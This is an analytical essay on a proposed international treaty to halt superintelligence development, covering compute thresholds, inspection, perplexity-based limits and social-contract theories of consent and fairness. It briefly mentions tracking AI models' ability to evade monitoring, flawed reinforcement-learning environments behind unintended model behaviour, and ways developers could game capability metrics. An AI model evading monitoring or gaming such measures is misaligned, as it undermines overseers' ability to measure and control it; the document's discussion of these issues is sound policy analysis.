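Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could easily do a training run that requires approval without getting it, but would need four years to reach the size at which runs are banned. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own close to that many. At the same price per chip, a hidden cluster of 1,000 would cost about $31 million and could reach the banned size in 23 days. Inspectors would therefore look for warehouses and could mostly ignore home computers.

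A cheater might try to link many small sites over the internet. To make this harder, the draft treats chips as one cluster if they work together or have fast connections, and limits their combined memory.

A monitored data centre with 100,000 chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in an afternoon if its government expelled the inspectors. A run that size would probably not produce a superintelligence, but the same chips could complete one a hundred times larger in 23 days. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a breakout might take a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI.

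### Better algorithms and fixed thresholds

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years into the treaty would produce a model as capable as one that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. After a little over four years, a model that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 10²², which 16 unmonitored chips can perform in two weeks.

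To give the same protection, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. At that point, inspectors would have to start watching ordinary computers. Progress can also come in jumps. According to one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years of average progress.

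A recent statement from Anthropic suggests that this problem is already serious. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that on 4 December 2026 the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and supported lowering the threshold for regulating large developers' models from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, the commenter backslashN called the figure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another commenter replied that McCandlish had said only "most", so Anthropic's largest models could have used more.

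The figure is a bigger problem for a treaty that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP than for the MIRI draft, whose ban starts a hundred times lower. But that margin would disappear in about four years if algorithms keep improving threefold each year, or in about two if they improve ninefold. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research.

### Limits on research

The draft treaty restricts research as well as training, because a limit on computing power alone would leave developers free to advance through better algorithms. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. The restrictions would also cover new approaches to AI that need so few chips that inspectors might not notice them until too late.

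Research is the hardest of the five objects to count. A new algorithm may fit on a page, and a scientist can work on it anywhere. Scher and colleagues rely on the fact that few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors and intelligence agencies could keep track of these people, interview them and protect whistleblowers. The list of approved techniques would also help, because an unfamiliar method in a monitored training run would be evidence of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues cite US restrictions on publishing nuclear research as a precedent.

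Counting researchers becomes less useful when AI can do the research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic states that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. A government could then dismiss its AI scientists and continue the work with software running on permitted chips. Inspectors would have to distinguish a model improving an AI algorithm from one writing ordinary code, perhaps in the same building. Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem and acknowledged that controlling how people run existing models would take more invasive measures than the draft contains.

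### How inspectors would check

Some of the proposed checks could work much sooner than others. Tracking new chips is probably the closest to ready, because governments could count them as they leave a few factories. Finding chips already in use would be harder. For this, the draft combines sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence and informants. Scher and colleagues do not want to rely on voluntary handovers, since the United States and China would each assume the other was keeping some chips back.

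On-site inspectors could count chips with existing methods. To learn what the chips were doing, they would first try to distinguish training a model from running a finished one (inference). Inspectors would initially need continuous physical access. Eventually, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could report remotely how the chips are used and reduce the number of visits, but these mechanisms are at an early stage, and an owner might avoid them by refusing a software update.

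Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. They depend on people being able to speak without ruining their careers or going to prison, which some governments would be unlikely to guarantee.

At the April 2026 workshop where Wan and colleagues counted oversight provisions, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari asked what past inspections could teach about AI. Their paper, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution in 47 percent of cases, about ten times the bilateral rate. Two states can arrange to inspect each other, as when about thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, but this would be much harder for hundreds of states.

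Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other. All ten clauses that protected spy satellites and similar national methods from interference were in bilateral treaties, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a multilateral AI treaty should include such a clause. These figures show what negotiators chose, not what worked. Several mechanisms come from the same treaty, so the 99 cases are not independent.

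Inspecting AI could be harder than inspecting chemical weapons in three ways. Inspectors would have to judge whether an AI capability was dangerous, while a chemical inspector can often test for a banned substance. Recruiting could also be harder, because international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Finally, the inspection rules for chemical weapons have lasted since 1997, but rules for AI might need rewriting every 6 to 24 months.

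Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new inspectorate that would continuously monitor electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and back this up with visits to the largest sites. Certain anomalies in the data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to accuse another. Reluctance to do so has kept members of the Chemical Weapons Convention from ever requesting a challenge inspection.

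The MIRI draft has a weak procedure for challenge inspections. Its council has to approve them and acts by consensus, which seems to let the United States or China block an inspection of itself. The two countries' own intelligence agencies would partly make up for this, and the draft supports such independent checks. Triggering inspections automatically would be better if it produced few false alarms, but nobody has shown that it would, and a great power could still refuse to let inspectors in.

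### Perplexity as a measure of capability

A treaty could avoid some of the trouble with algorithms by limiting what a model can do, regardless of how its developer trained it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure that companies could share.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large body of data. The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the correct tokens, so a model that always gives the correct token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity is better, and researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss.

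Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to pass a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI exceeds human ability, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They wrote that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

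A limit on perplexity would stay effective for longer than a limit on compute, because a better pretraining algorithm lowers a model's perplexity even if the developer uses no extra chips.

But scores from different companies are hard to compare. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one sixteenth. The first treats the word as one token and has a perplexity of 16. The second splits it into two tokens with a probability of one quarter each and has a perplexity of 4, although its prediction is no better. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. An auditor could fix most of this problem by scoring every model per character on the same secret texts. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026, *Analysis of limiting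 pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*) think a third party could assemble such a test fairly easily.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published his company's loss figures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not reflect progress from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems and completing tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

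He also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing training in ways that worsen a model's loss without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example: a model that never writes the letter Z gives every word containing it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the training code and retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities.

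Finally, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes a related worry that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

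OpenAI's history supports Kaplan's first point. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart. If those scores are comparable, a limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed almost everything OpenAI released in between. Pretraining has since improved quickly again, so a limit might restrict more now.

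Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures track the danger more directly, but they require outsiders to see far more of a company's work. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had unusually deep access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and treaty inspectors might do the same. But METR was there at Anthropic's invitation. The Chinese government would have little reason to believe inspectors who vouched for an American company but could not show their evidence.

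### The case against compute limits

Critics argue that compute limits measure the wrong thing, and the evidence has grown. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o with less than 10 percent more compute. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that lawmakers were relying on the link between pretraining and capability just as companies turned to other methods.

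A small model can also learn from a large one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance for about 3 percent of the training compute. Under the MIRI draft, existing frontier models would remain available as teachers. Inspectors could leave distillation off the list of approved techniques, but they could not control which techniques developers use in runs below 10²² FLOP. Users can also make a model much more capable without training it, by giving it tools or more time to reason.

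The limit could also prohibit much harmless work. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and anyone can already download both. A university would break the treaty by training a new model on that scale, even if it turned out weaker than either. Scher and colleagues can reply that the same amount of training will produce much more capable models in a few years, so a safe limit has to look too strict at first. That reply is fair, but it means governments would have to forbid harmless models because of what others may build later.

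Compute limits may still be a good way to decide which models deserve a closer look, and Epoch AI does not conclude that they are useless. A treaty that bans training above a threshold depends more on compute being an accurate measure of danger, because any dangerous model below the threshold would be legal.

### The case against any halt

Other critics would reject a halt even if inspectors could measure AI perfectly. A halt would delay new medicines and economic growth, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much danger it removes. If the loss from each year of delay equals 0.1 percent of what a catastrophe would destroy, a 20-year halt loses 2 percent and is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. If the yearly loss is 1 percent, the halt has to lower the probability by more than 20 points. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe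 at 10 percent should then refuse a 20-year halt even if it would remove the danger completely, although a five-year halt might still be worthwhile.

A halt might also fail to make AI safer. Researchers may need more capable models to discover how such models go wrong, and AI could do much of the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues think using AI for this research might work if developers became much more cautious, but that relying on it would be irresponsible. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones may not be trustworthy enough to use. Some failures will appear only in stronger systems, but researchers do not yet fully understand existing models, so they would have plenty to study during a halt.

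Many people would rather build defences than agree to a halt, as societies have done against most dangerous technologies. Better vaccines and more secure software would be useful with or without a treaty. Scher and colleagues reply that attackers may move faster than defenders, and that defence against some threats, possibly including biological weapons, may never become practical. This is a reason not to rely on defences alone, but it doesn't show that a halt is better, since less drastic measures could also give defenders more time.

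A halt that ends suddenly could be worse than a slower race. Larsen and colleagues describe an "overhang" of algorithms that developers have discovered but are not allowed to use. If the limit broke down, a company could apply them all at once and nearly return to the old trend of progress, leaving little time to react. Restricting research would reduce this overhang, but the chips would remain. Larsen and colleagues still think a temporary slowdown can be worthwhile if the time gained outweighs the faster progress later.

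Such a treaty could also endanger freedom, because governments would monitor large computers, keep track of scientists and decide which ideas people may pursue, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues answer that without a halt, a superintelligence could give a handful of people unrivalled power. That answer applies mainly if someone builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, which they consider unlikely. Concentrated power is the more serious threat for people who think alignment will probably succeed, but they may doubt that an agreement run by the American and Chinese governments would protect them from it.

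A halt would also restrain honest governments more than any that managed to hide a project. Scher and colleagues admit they cannot predict how well their safeguards would work. World leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

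## Consent: whose agreement makes a treaty legitimate

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would set limits on AI, and other states could accept those limits or lose access to AI chips. The two countries have about a fifth of the world's population, so most people would live under rules their own governments had no part in writing. In the social contract tradition, the usual test of such rules is whether the people living under them have consented. But philosophers disagree about what counts as consent, so a treaty can pass one version of the test and fail another.

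### Explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent

Explicit consent is a deliberate statement of agreement, such as a signature or a vote. Tacit consent is agreement that others infer from what a person does, such as staying in a country. Hypothetical consent is agreement that people would give under certain conditions, usually fair ones, whether or not they have ever given it.

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke argued that nobody can come under political power without their own consent. People who unite into a community also agree to accept majority decisions, since a community that needed everyone's agreement each time could hardly act. Few people give express consent, so Locke added that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads tacitly consents to its laws. Tacit consent ends when the person gives up the land or leaves, while express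 consent makes someone a permanent member.

For Rousseau, citizens consent mainly by making laws together. In *Voting*, a chapter of *The Social Contract*, he wrote that only the original compact needs unanimity. People who oppose it stay outside it, as "foreigners among citizens", without invalidating it. Afterwards the majority binds everyone. He thought that even citizens who lose a vote have consented to the result, because they were voting on what the common good requires and were mistaken about it. This is hard to accept when the majority might be the mistaken side, and Rousseau admitted that his argument holds only while the majority still aims at the common good.

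David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), attacked the idea of tacit consent. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages has no real choice about leaving. To say that he consents by staying, Hume wrote, is like saying that a man whom others carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority because he does not jump into the sea. Locke might answer that tacit consent only obliges people to obey while they remain. But the peasant cannot end that obligation either. (Rousseau, who also wrote that "residence constitutes consent", limited this to free states, since poverty or violence may keep people in other states against their will.)

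Hume also thought history contradicted the theory that government rests on consent. He argued that almost all governments began in conquest or usurpation, and that even in the English Revolution of 1688, a majority of a body of seven hundred changed the succession for nearly ten million people. He still called consent "the best and most sacred" foundation of government, but he thought it so rare that governments must have another foundation too.

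Rawls avoided Hume's objection by asking only what people would choose from behind the veil of ignorance. But it is not obvious why an agreement that nobody made should bind anyone. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". In his example, someone who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday discovers on Tuesday that it is valuable. A court could not fairly make them sell it at that price on Wednesday.

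Dworkin allowed that imagined agreement can point to a good argument. If poker players find that the deck is a card short, they might tell a player who is about to win that he would have agreed beforehand to abandon the hand, but they really mean that abandoning it is fair. Rawls similarly held that the conditions he imposed on the choice are ones that people already accept or could come to accept after reflection. Clayton (2015) notes in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning* that Dworkin used hypothetical reasoning in his own theory of justice. So a hypothetical contract may show that a treaty's terms are fair, but it does not give anyone the authority to impose them.

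### Governments consent for their peoples

Governments consent to treaties, and their peoples may or may not have consented to their governments. International law deals almost entirely with the first kind of consent, so a dictator's ratification binds a country as firmly as an elected parliament's. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can represent a state without showing any special authority. A state cannot escape a treaty by showing that its leaders broke domestic law when they agreed to it, unless the violation was obvious and concerned a fundamentally important rule about who may make treaties.

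In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke gave a reason for leaving treaties to governments, which was that each community is a single body that remains in a state of nature toward all others. He called the community's power over war, peace, leagues and alliances "federative". The legal scholar Thomas Poole, in *Locke on the Federative*, sees this power as a mixture of strategy and law, and thinks Locke played down the legal side. Even people who have accepted their government may thus have little control over the treaties it makes.

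Requiring full popular consent at both levels would be too strict. Soviet citizens could not vote their leaders out, but few people would call the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles illegitimate for that reason. The ban made Soviet citizens safer, and they would have had no more say over the missiles without it. It also mostly restricted what governments could do.

An AI treaty like the MIRI draft would restrict private citizens, especially scientists, much more than a limit on missiles does. A government that its people never chose could use the treaty as an excuse for surveillance it already wanted. The second level of consent therefore matters more for an AI treaty, and a vote in a freely elected legislature would make the treaty more legitimate than a minister's signature would.

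### Agreement under threat

Hobbes thought that fear does not invalidate an agreement. He held that a prisoner of war who promises a ransom in return for his life must pay it, and that a weaker prince who accepts a bad peace from a stronger one "is bound to keep it" unless a new and just cause of fear arises. His theory of government depends on this view, because it holds that people set up governments out of fear. Rousseau held that force creates no right to obedience. He wrote that a people under compulsion does well to obey, but does better to throw off the yoke as soon as it can.

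The law is now mostly consistent with Rousseau's view. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty is void if a state procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. Consent obtained by threatening a state's representative also has no legal effect. A state that discovers fraud or bribery can no longer challenge the treaty on that ground if it then goes along with it. The Convention does not apply this rule to coercion, which makes sense because the coercion that made a state sign may also keep it from objecting.

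Hobbes's view has some merit. If fear always made agreements void, a country losing a war could not make a binding peace, and the winner would have less reason to stop fighting. The Convention's rule mainly denies aggressors a legal reward, and it allows such a peace when the winner used force lawfully, for example in self-defence.

Under the rule, a treaty between states that fear each other can still be valid. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms treaties while each could destroy the other, but neither threatened to attack unless the other signed. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI because each feared the other's projects, their treaty would be valid for the same reason. But if the two countries made a smaller state sign by threatening to bomb its data centres, that treaty would probably be void, unless the Security Council had authorised the threat.

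Withholding chips is different because it involves no force. During negotiations on the Vienna Convention, some developing countries wanted the rule against force to cover economic pressure too. The conference condemned such pressure in a separate declaration but did not make it a ground for voiding treaties. A state that joined an AI treaty only to keep its supply of chips would therefore have given legally valid consent, though Hume might have thought it had little choice.

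### Five theories applied to AI

In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) judge the use and governance of AI by the theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Robert Nozick, a libertarian who thought the state should do little more than protect rights and enforce voluntary agreements. They compare what each theory requires for the three kinds of consent and for three kinds of legitimacy. Authority has procedural legitimacy if it follows established rules, moral-substantive legitimacy if it meets ethical standards such as fairness, and recognitional legitimacy if the people under it accept its right to govern.

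| Theorist | What makes authority legitimate | Difficulty in judging AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | It keeps the peace | Opaque profiling can do harm without causing disorder |
| Locke | People consent to it and it protects their rights | People often cannot opt out of public services that use AI |
| Rousseau | Citizens make the laws together | Technical systems contain rules that citizens never see |
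| Rawls | People would choose its principles under fair conditions | Few people have the information to judge the systems |
| Nozick | It respects rights and voluntary agreements | Companies can gain great power without clearly violating anyone's rights |

Chung and Schiff find that current AI governance falls short under all five theories and that no theory is adequate alone, so they propose a hybrid that draws on each. It would require a named authority to answer for each system (Hobbes), enable officials to reverse decisions affecting people's rights (Locke), and involve the public, for instance through citizens' assemblies (Rousseau). Governments would also test systems for unfair effects (Rawls) and leave people practical alternatives to using them (Nozick).

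The study covers AI in public administration, such as welfare and policing, but not arms control or limits on development. Its hybrid also gives little guidance when the principles conflict, such as when a company objects that a fairness rule interferes with voluntary agreements. The finding of failure under all five theories seems too sweeping. Hobbes asked little of a government beyond keeping order, so it is unclear why an opaque welfare system would fail his test.

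Chung and Schiff observe that all five theories mainly concern authority within a single state, whereas AI companies operate across borders, a point that applies directly to treaties. They suggest combining local participation and national accountability with international ethics councils, but they do not explain who would choose the councils or what would happen if a powerful state ignored them.

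The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argued in 2024 that good results are not enough to make global governance legitimate, and that it must also meet a minimum standard of democracy. In their view, much existing global governance of AI does not. By this standard, a US-China agreement that prevented a catastrophe could still lack legitimacy. Someone who expects a catastrophe soon might reasonably accept such an agreement anyway, at least for a while.

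### What the public says

Opinion polls give some idea of what people would agree to. In a 2025 survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 70 percent thought AI needed regulation. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled American adults the same year and found that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI before it was proven safe, or at all.

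These answers are weak evidence of support for a particular treaty. Regulation could mean anything from labels on AI-generated images to a ban on large training runs. People who want to delay superhuman AI might change their minds if the question mentioned slower medical progress or inspectors in laboratories. In some countries, people may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

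A favourable poll is closer to hypothetical consent than to explicit consent. It may show that people would accept a limit, but answering a survey does not authorise anyone to impose one. Polls are most useful for testing a government's claim that its public would never accept limits.

### States and people outside the negotiations

Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty binds an outside state only if that state accepts the obligation expressly and in writing. This is stricter than Locke's test, since a state does not take on a treaty's duties merely by trading with the states that joined it. If the United States and China banned training runs above a certain size by treaty, India could still lawfully carry one out unless it had joined.

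In practice, India might be unable to get the chips. The United States and China could say they are only deciding what to sell, and Nozick would probably agree. Their case is strongest when they mainly restrain themselves, because they don't need anyone else's consent to build less. It is weaker if they keep the most capable existing models while stopping others from catching up, and weaker still if they threaten sabotage.

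Many countries build no frontier AI but would suffer as much from a catastrophe as the countries that do. People in Kenya, for example, have consented to neither a US-China treaty nor a US-China race. The lack of consent is therefore a reason to give these countries a say, rather than a reason to reject a treaty and let the race continue.

It is less clear how much say each state should have. If every state had one vote, the 129 least populous members of the United Nations could form a two-thirds majority while representing less than a tenth of the world's people. Weighting votes by population would favour India and China, whose governments might vote very differently from their citizens. Whichever rule negotiators chose, some people would have good reason to say it did not represent them.

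Nobody can ask future generations for their consent to a treaty. Locke held that parents cannot bind their children by any agreement, and that each person consents separately on coming of age. Hume replied that this would work if generations replaced one another all at once, as silkworms do, but that because people are born and die continually, the young mostly have to accept the institutions they find. A halt on AI lasting decades would bind many people who were not yet born when it began.

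The consent of future people can only be hypothetical, and it is hard to say what they would choose. They would presumably want a world to be born into, which favours caution, but those who would otherwise have lived to benefit from better medicines might prefer faster progress. A treaty that halts development would leave future people with more choices than a catastrophe would, because later governments could repeal the halt but nobody could undo human extinction. Repeal would come too late, however, for people who had died during the delay from diseases that faster progress could have cured.

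AI companies have great influence but no formal place in a treaty. Amazon's revenue in 2024 was about $638 billion, more than most governments collect in taxes, but the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* covers only agreements between states. *Social Contract for the AI Age* (Dukakis, Vīķe-Freiberga and colleagues, 2020) proposes an international system that would connect governments with companies and other institutions. Companies could offer technical knowledge, and an agreement might fail if they all resisted it.

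That does not mean a treaty needs technology companies' consent to be legitimate. A company's owners and employees already count as citizens, so giving the company its own vote would count them twice. Chung and Schiff also point out that technology companies do some of the work of governments, such as verifying identities, without facing the same tests of legitimacy. The public's lack of consent to what the companies do seems a more serious problem than the companies' lack of consent to a treaty.

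### Consensus and the Oslo process

The rules of a negotiation also affect whose consent matters. Under consensus, one state can prevent all the others from adopting a text. Wan and colleagues describe how some states that wanted to ban cluster munitions got around this problem in 2007. These weapons scatter many small bombs over a wide area, some of which fail to explode at first and later kill civilians. Talks within an existing UN weapons convention required consensus and had stalled, so these states began separate negotiations, known as the Oslo process.

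The states that negotiated the Convention on Cluster Munitions committed themselves to its goal before negotiating and set a two-year deadline. They included civil society groups and allowed voting, so no single state had a veto. They agreed on the text in 2008 without needing a vote, but the possibility of one probably helped, because a state that held out could not stop the others. More than 100 states have joined the convention.

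A vote in such a negotiation settles the treaty's text. Each state then decides whether to join, so none is bound against its will, much as those who oppose the social compact in Rousseau's account remain outside it. A state that blocks a text under consensus rules protects its own freedom, but it also stops other states from making an agreement among themselves in that forum.

But the United States, Russia and China all stayed outside the convention, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Wan and colleagues think the ban has still hurt the reputations of states that use them. Several American allies objected to the United States supplying the weapons to Ukraine in 2023, but it went ahead. Lithuania, worried about Russia, left the convention in 2025. The ban probably influences governments much less when they fear losing a war than when they have little need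 for the weapons.

Wan and colleagues recommend the same approach for autonomous weapons, where it could do some good even if the great powers don't join. Each state that gives up cluster munitions spares some civilians, whatever other states do, and the same might be true of some autonomous weapons. But a ban on superintelligence that left out the United States and China would be mostly symbolic.

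An Oslo process for advanced AI would thus have the consent of many states but little power over the main developers. The MIRI council would have that power, but with the consent of only two states at first. As a compromise, the United States and China could agree on initial limits and then submit them to a wider conference that could amend them by vote. The two might refuse to give up control, but promising to hold the conference by a fixed date would give other states a better reason to cooperate in the meantime.

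Rousseau suggested two rules for deciding how large a majority to require. The more serious a question is, the closer the vote should be to unanimous. The more urgent it is, the smaller the majority can be, and a majority of one vote is enough if the decision cannot wait. Limits on AI could be both serious and urgent, in which case the rules conflict. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by allowing emergency changes, which give one official more power than Rousseau would give a one-vote majority, but only for thirty days.

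## Fair terms: how benefits and burdens are divided

A state may freely accept a bad bargain because it has no better option, so its consent does not show that the terms are fair. Philosophers in the social contract tradition mainly judge terms by asking what people would agree to, but they differ on whether to assume that those people know their own bargaining power.

### Dividing a hundred

Hobbes allowed power to shape an agreement, since he thought a weaker prince must keep even a harsh peace he has accepted. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier based a theory of fairness on bargaining between self-interested people. Each side first claims as much as it can without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. Both then make concessions, which Gauthier measured as a share of what each side could have gained. He considered an outcome fair if it made the largest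 of these shares as small as possible.

Suppose two states can divide 100 if they agree, but without a deal the stronger would get 40 and the weaker 10. The deal creates a surplus of 50, so the stronger state can claim up to 90 and the weaker up to 60. If each gives up half of its possible gain, the stronger gets 65 and the weaker 35, which is the same as splitting the surplus equally.

Rawls would object that the stronger state ends up with 30 more only because it started with 30 more. Behind his veil of ignorance, the two negotiators would not know which state they represented, so neither would want the starting advantage to count. They would reject 65 and 35 and choose 50 each, unless an unequal division helped whichever state got less. If letting the stronger state have 75 raised the total to 130, the weaker would get 55, and both negotiators could accept that.

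Gauthier's approach can reward states for arming before they negotiate. If the weaker state spends 5 on weapons that raise what it could get without a deal from 10 to 30, its share of the 100 rises from 35 to 45. Gauthier tried to prevent this by excluding anything a party had gained by making others worse off. If 20 of the stronger state's 40 came from threats, for example, the starting points would be 20 and 10, and the fair division would be 55 and 45. But states seldom agree on which of their advantages came from threats.

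Rawls's approach can produce terms that the strong refuse. The stronger state would accept 50 if it could get only 40 alone, but not if it could get 60. Weaker parties may also refuse terms they consider unequal. Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that even if people are unequal, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so others must grant them equality. A weak state that can cause enough trouble may therefore get better terms than its strength alone would suggest.

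### The Law of Peoples

Rawls did not extend his domestic principles to the whole world. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the representatives behind the veil speak for whole peoples and do not know how large, rich or powerful their own people is. They agree to respect one another's independence, keep treaties, honour human rights and help societies that cannot yet sustain decent institutions, but not to arrange the world economy to benefit the worst off as much as possible.

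Rawls thought a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions, and much less on its natural resources. He imagined two countries that start out equally rich. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more leisurely life. Decades later the first is twice as wealthy, and Rawls considered it wrong to tax that country for the other's benefit. He thought aid should stop once a society could manage its own affairs.

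Another reason, according to Rolf, is that Rawls saw states as self-sufficient, so cooperation seemed less essential for them than for individuals. Rolf doubts that states are still self-sufficient, because whole countries now specialise in manufacturing, trade or finance.

The political theorist Charles Beitz had already argued for a global principle in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He reasoned that nobody deserves to be born in an oil-rich country, so representatives who did not know what resources their country had would agree to share them. He also argued that trade and investment tie countries into a single system of cooperation, so Rawls's concern for the worst off should apply to individuals everywhere. After Rawls published his example of the two countries, critics including Beitz replied that children in the leisurely country never chose the policy that left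 them poorer.

Beitz has the better argument about children, but his approach is harder to turn into a treaty. If the weaker state in the example had four times as many people, equal shares per person would give it 80 and leave the stronger state 20, half of what it could get without a deal. The disagreement matters less than it seems for an AI treaty, because Rawls also wanted peoples to make agreements as equals and to correct unjustified effects of the organisations they set up. Both philosophers would therefore have reason to object to a treaty that gave richer countries the benefits and poorer ones the burdens.

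### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best-known treaty to give its members openly unequal rights. The United Nations' *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it had done so in 1964, but India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only by forgoing nuclear weapons, as Article II requires of all other members. Those members must also accept IAEA safeguards, which the treaty does not require of the five nuclear-weapon states.

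In return, Article IV recognises every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article V promised the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers hoped to use to dig canals and harbours. The nuclear-weapon states were to supply the explosives as cheaply as possible, without charging for research. The idea proved impractical, and members gained nothing from the promise.

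Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but gives no deadline or numbers. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found unanimously that states must also bring such negotiations to a conclusion. In 2000 the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. On joining the treaty, the other members had immediately given up the option of acquiring nuclear weapons, while the five had only promised to negotiate about the weapons they already had.

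### Whether the nuclear states have delivered

The nuclear-weapon states have made some progress on disarmament, with the world's stockpile falling from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. But the United States and Russia made most of the cuts, and the last treaty limits on their arsenals expired in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, none of the five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI.

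The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, made a similar complaint in April 2026. Its *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026) calls the modernisation of arsenals a new arms race and a clear violation of Article VI. It adds that when members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, they did not agree to let anyone keep nuclear weapons forever.

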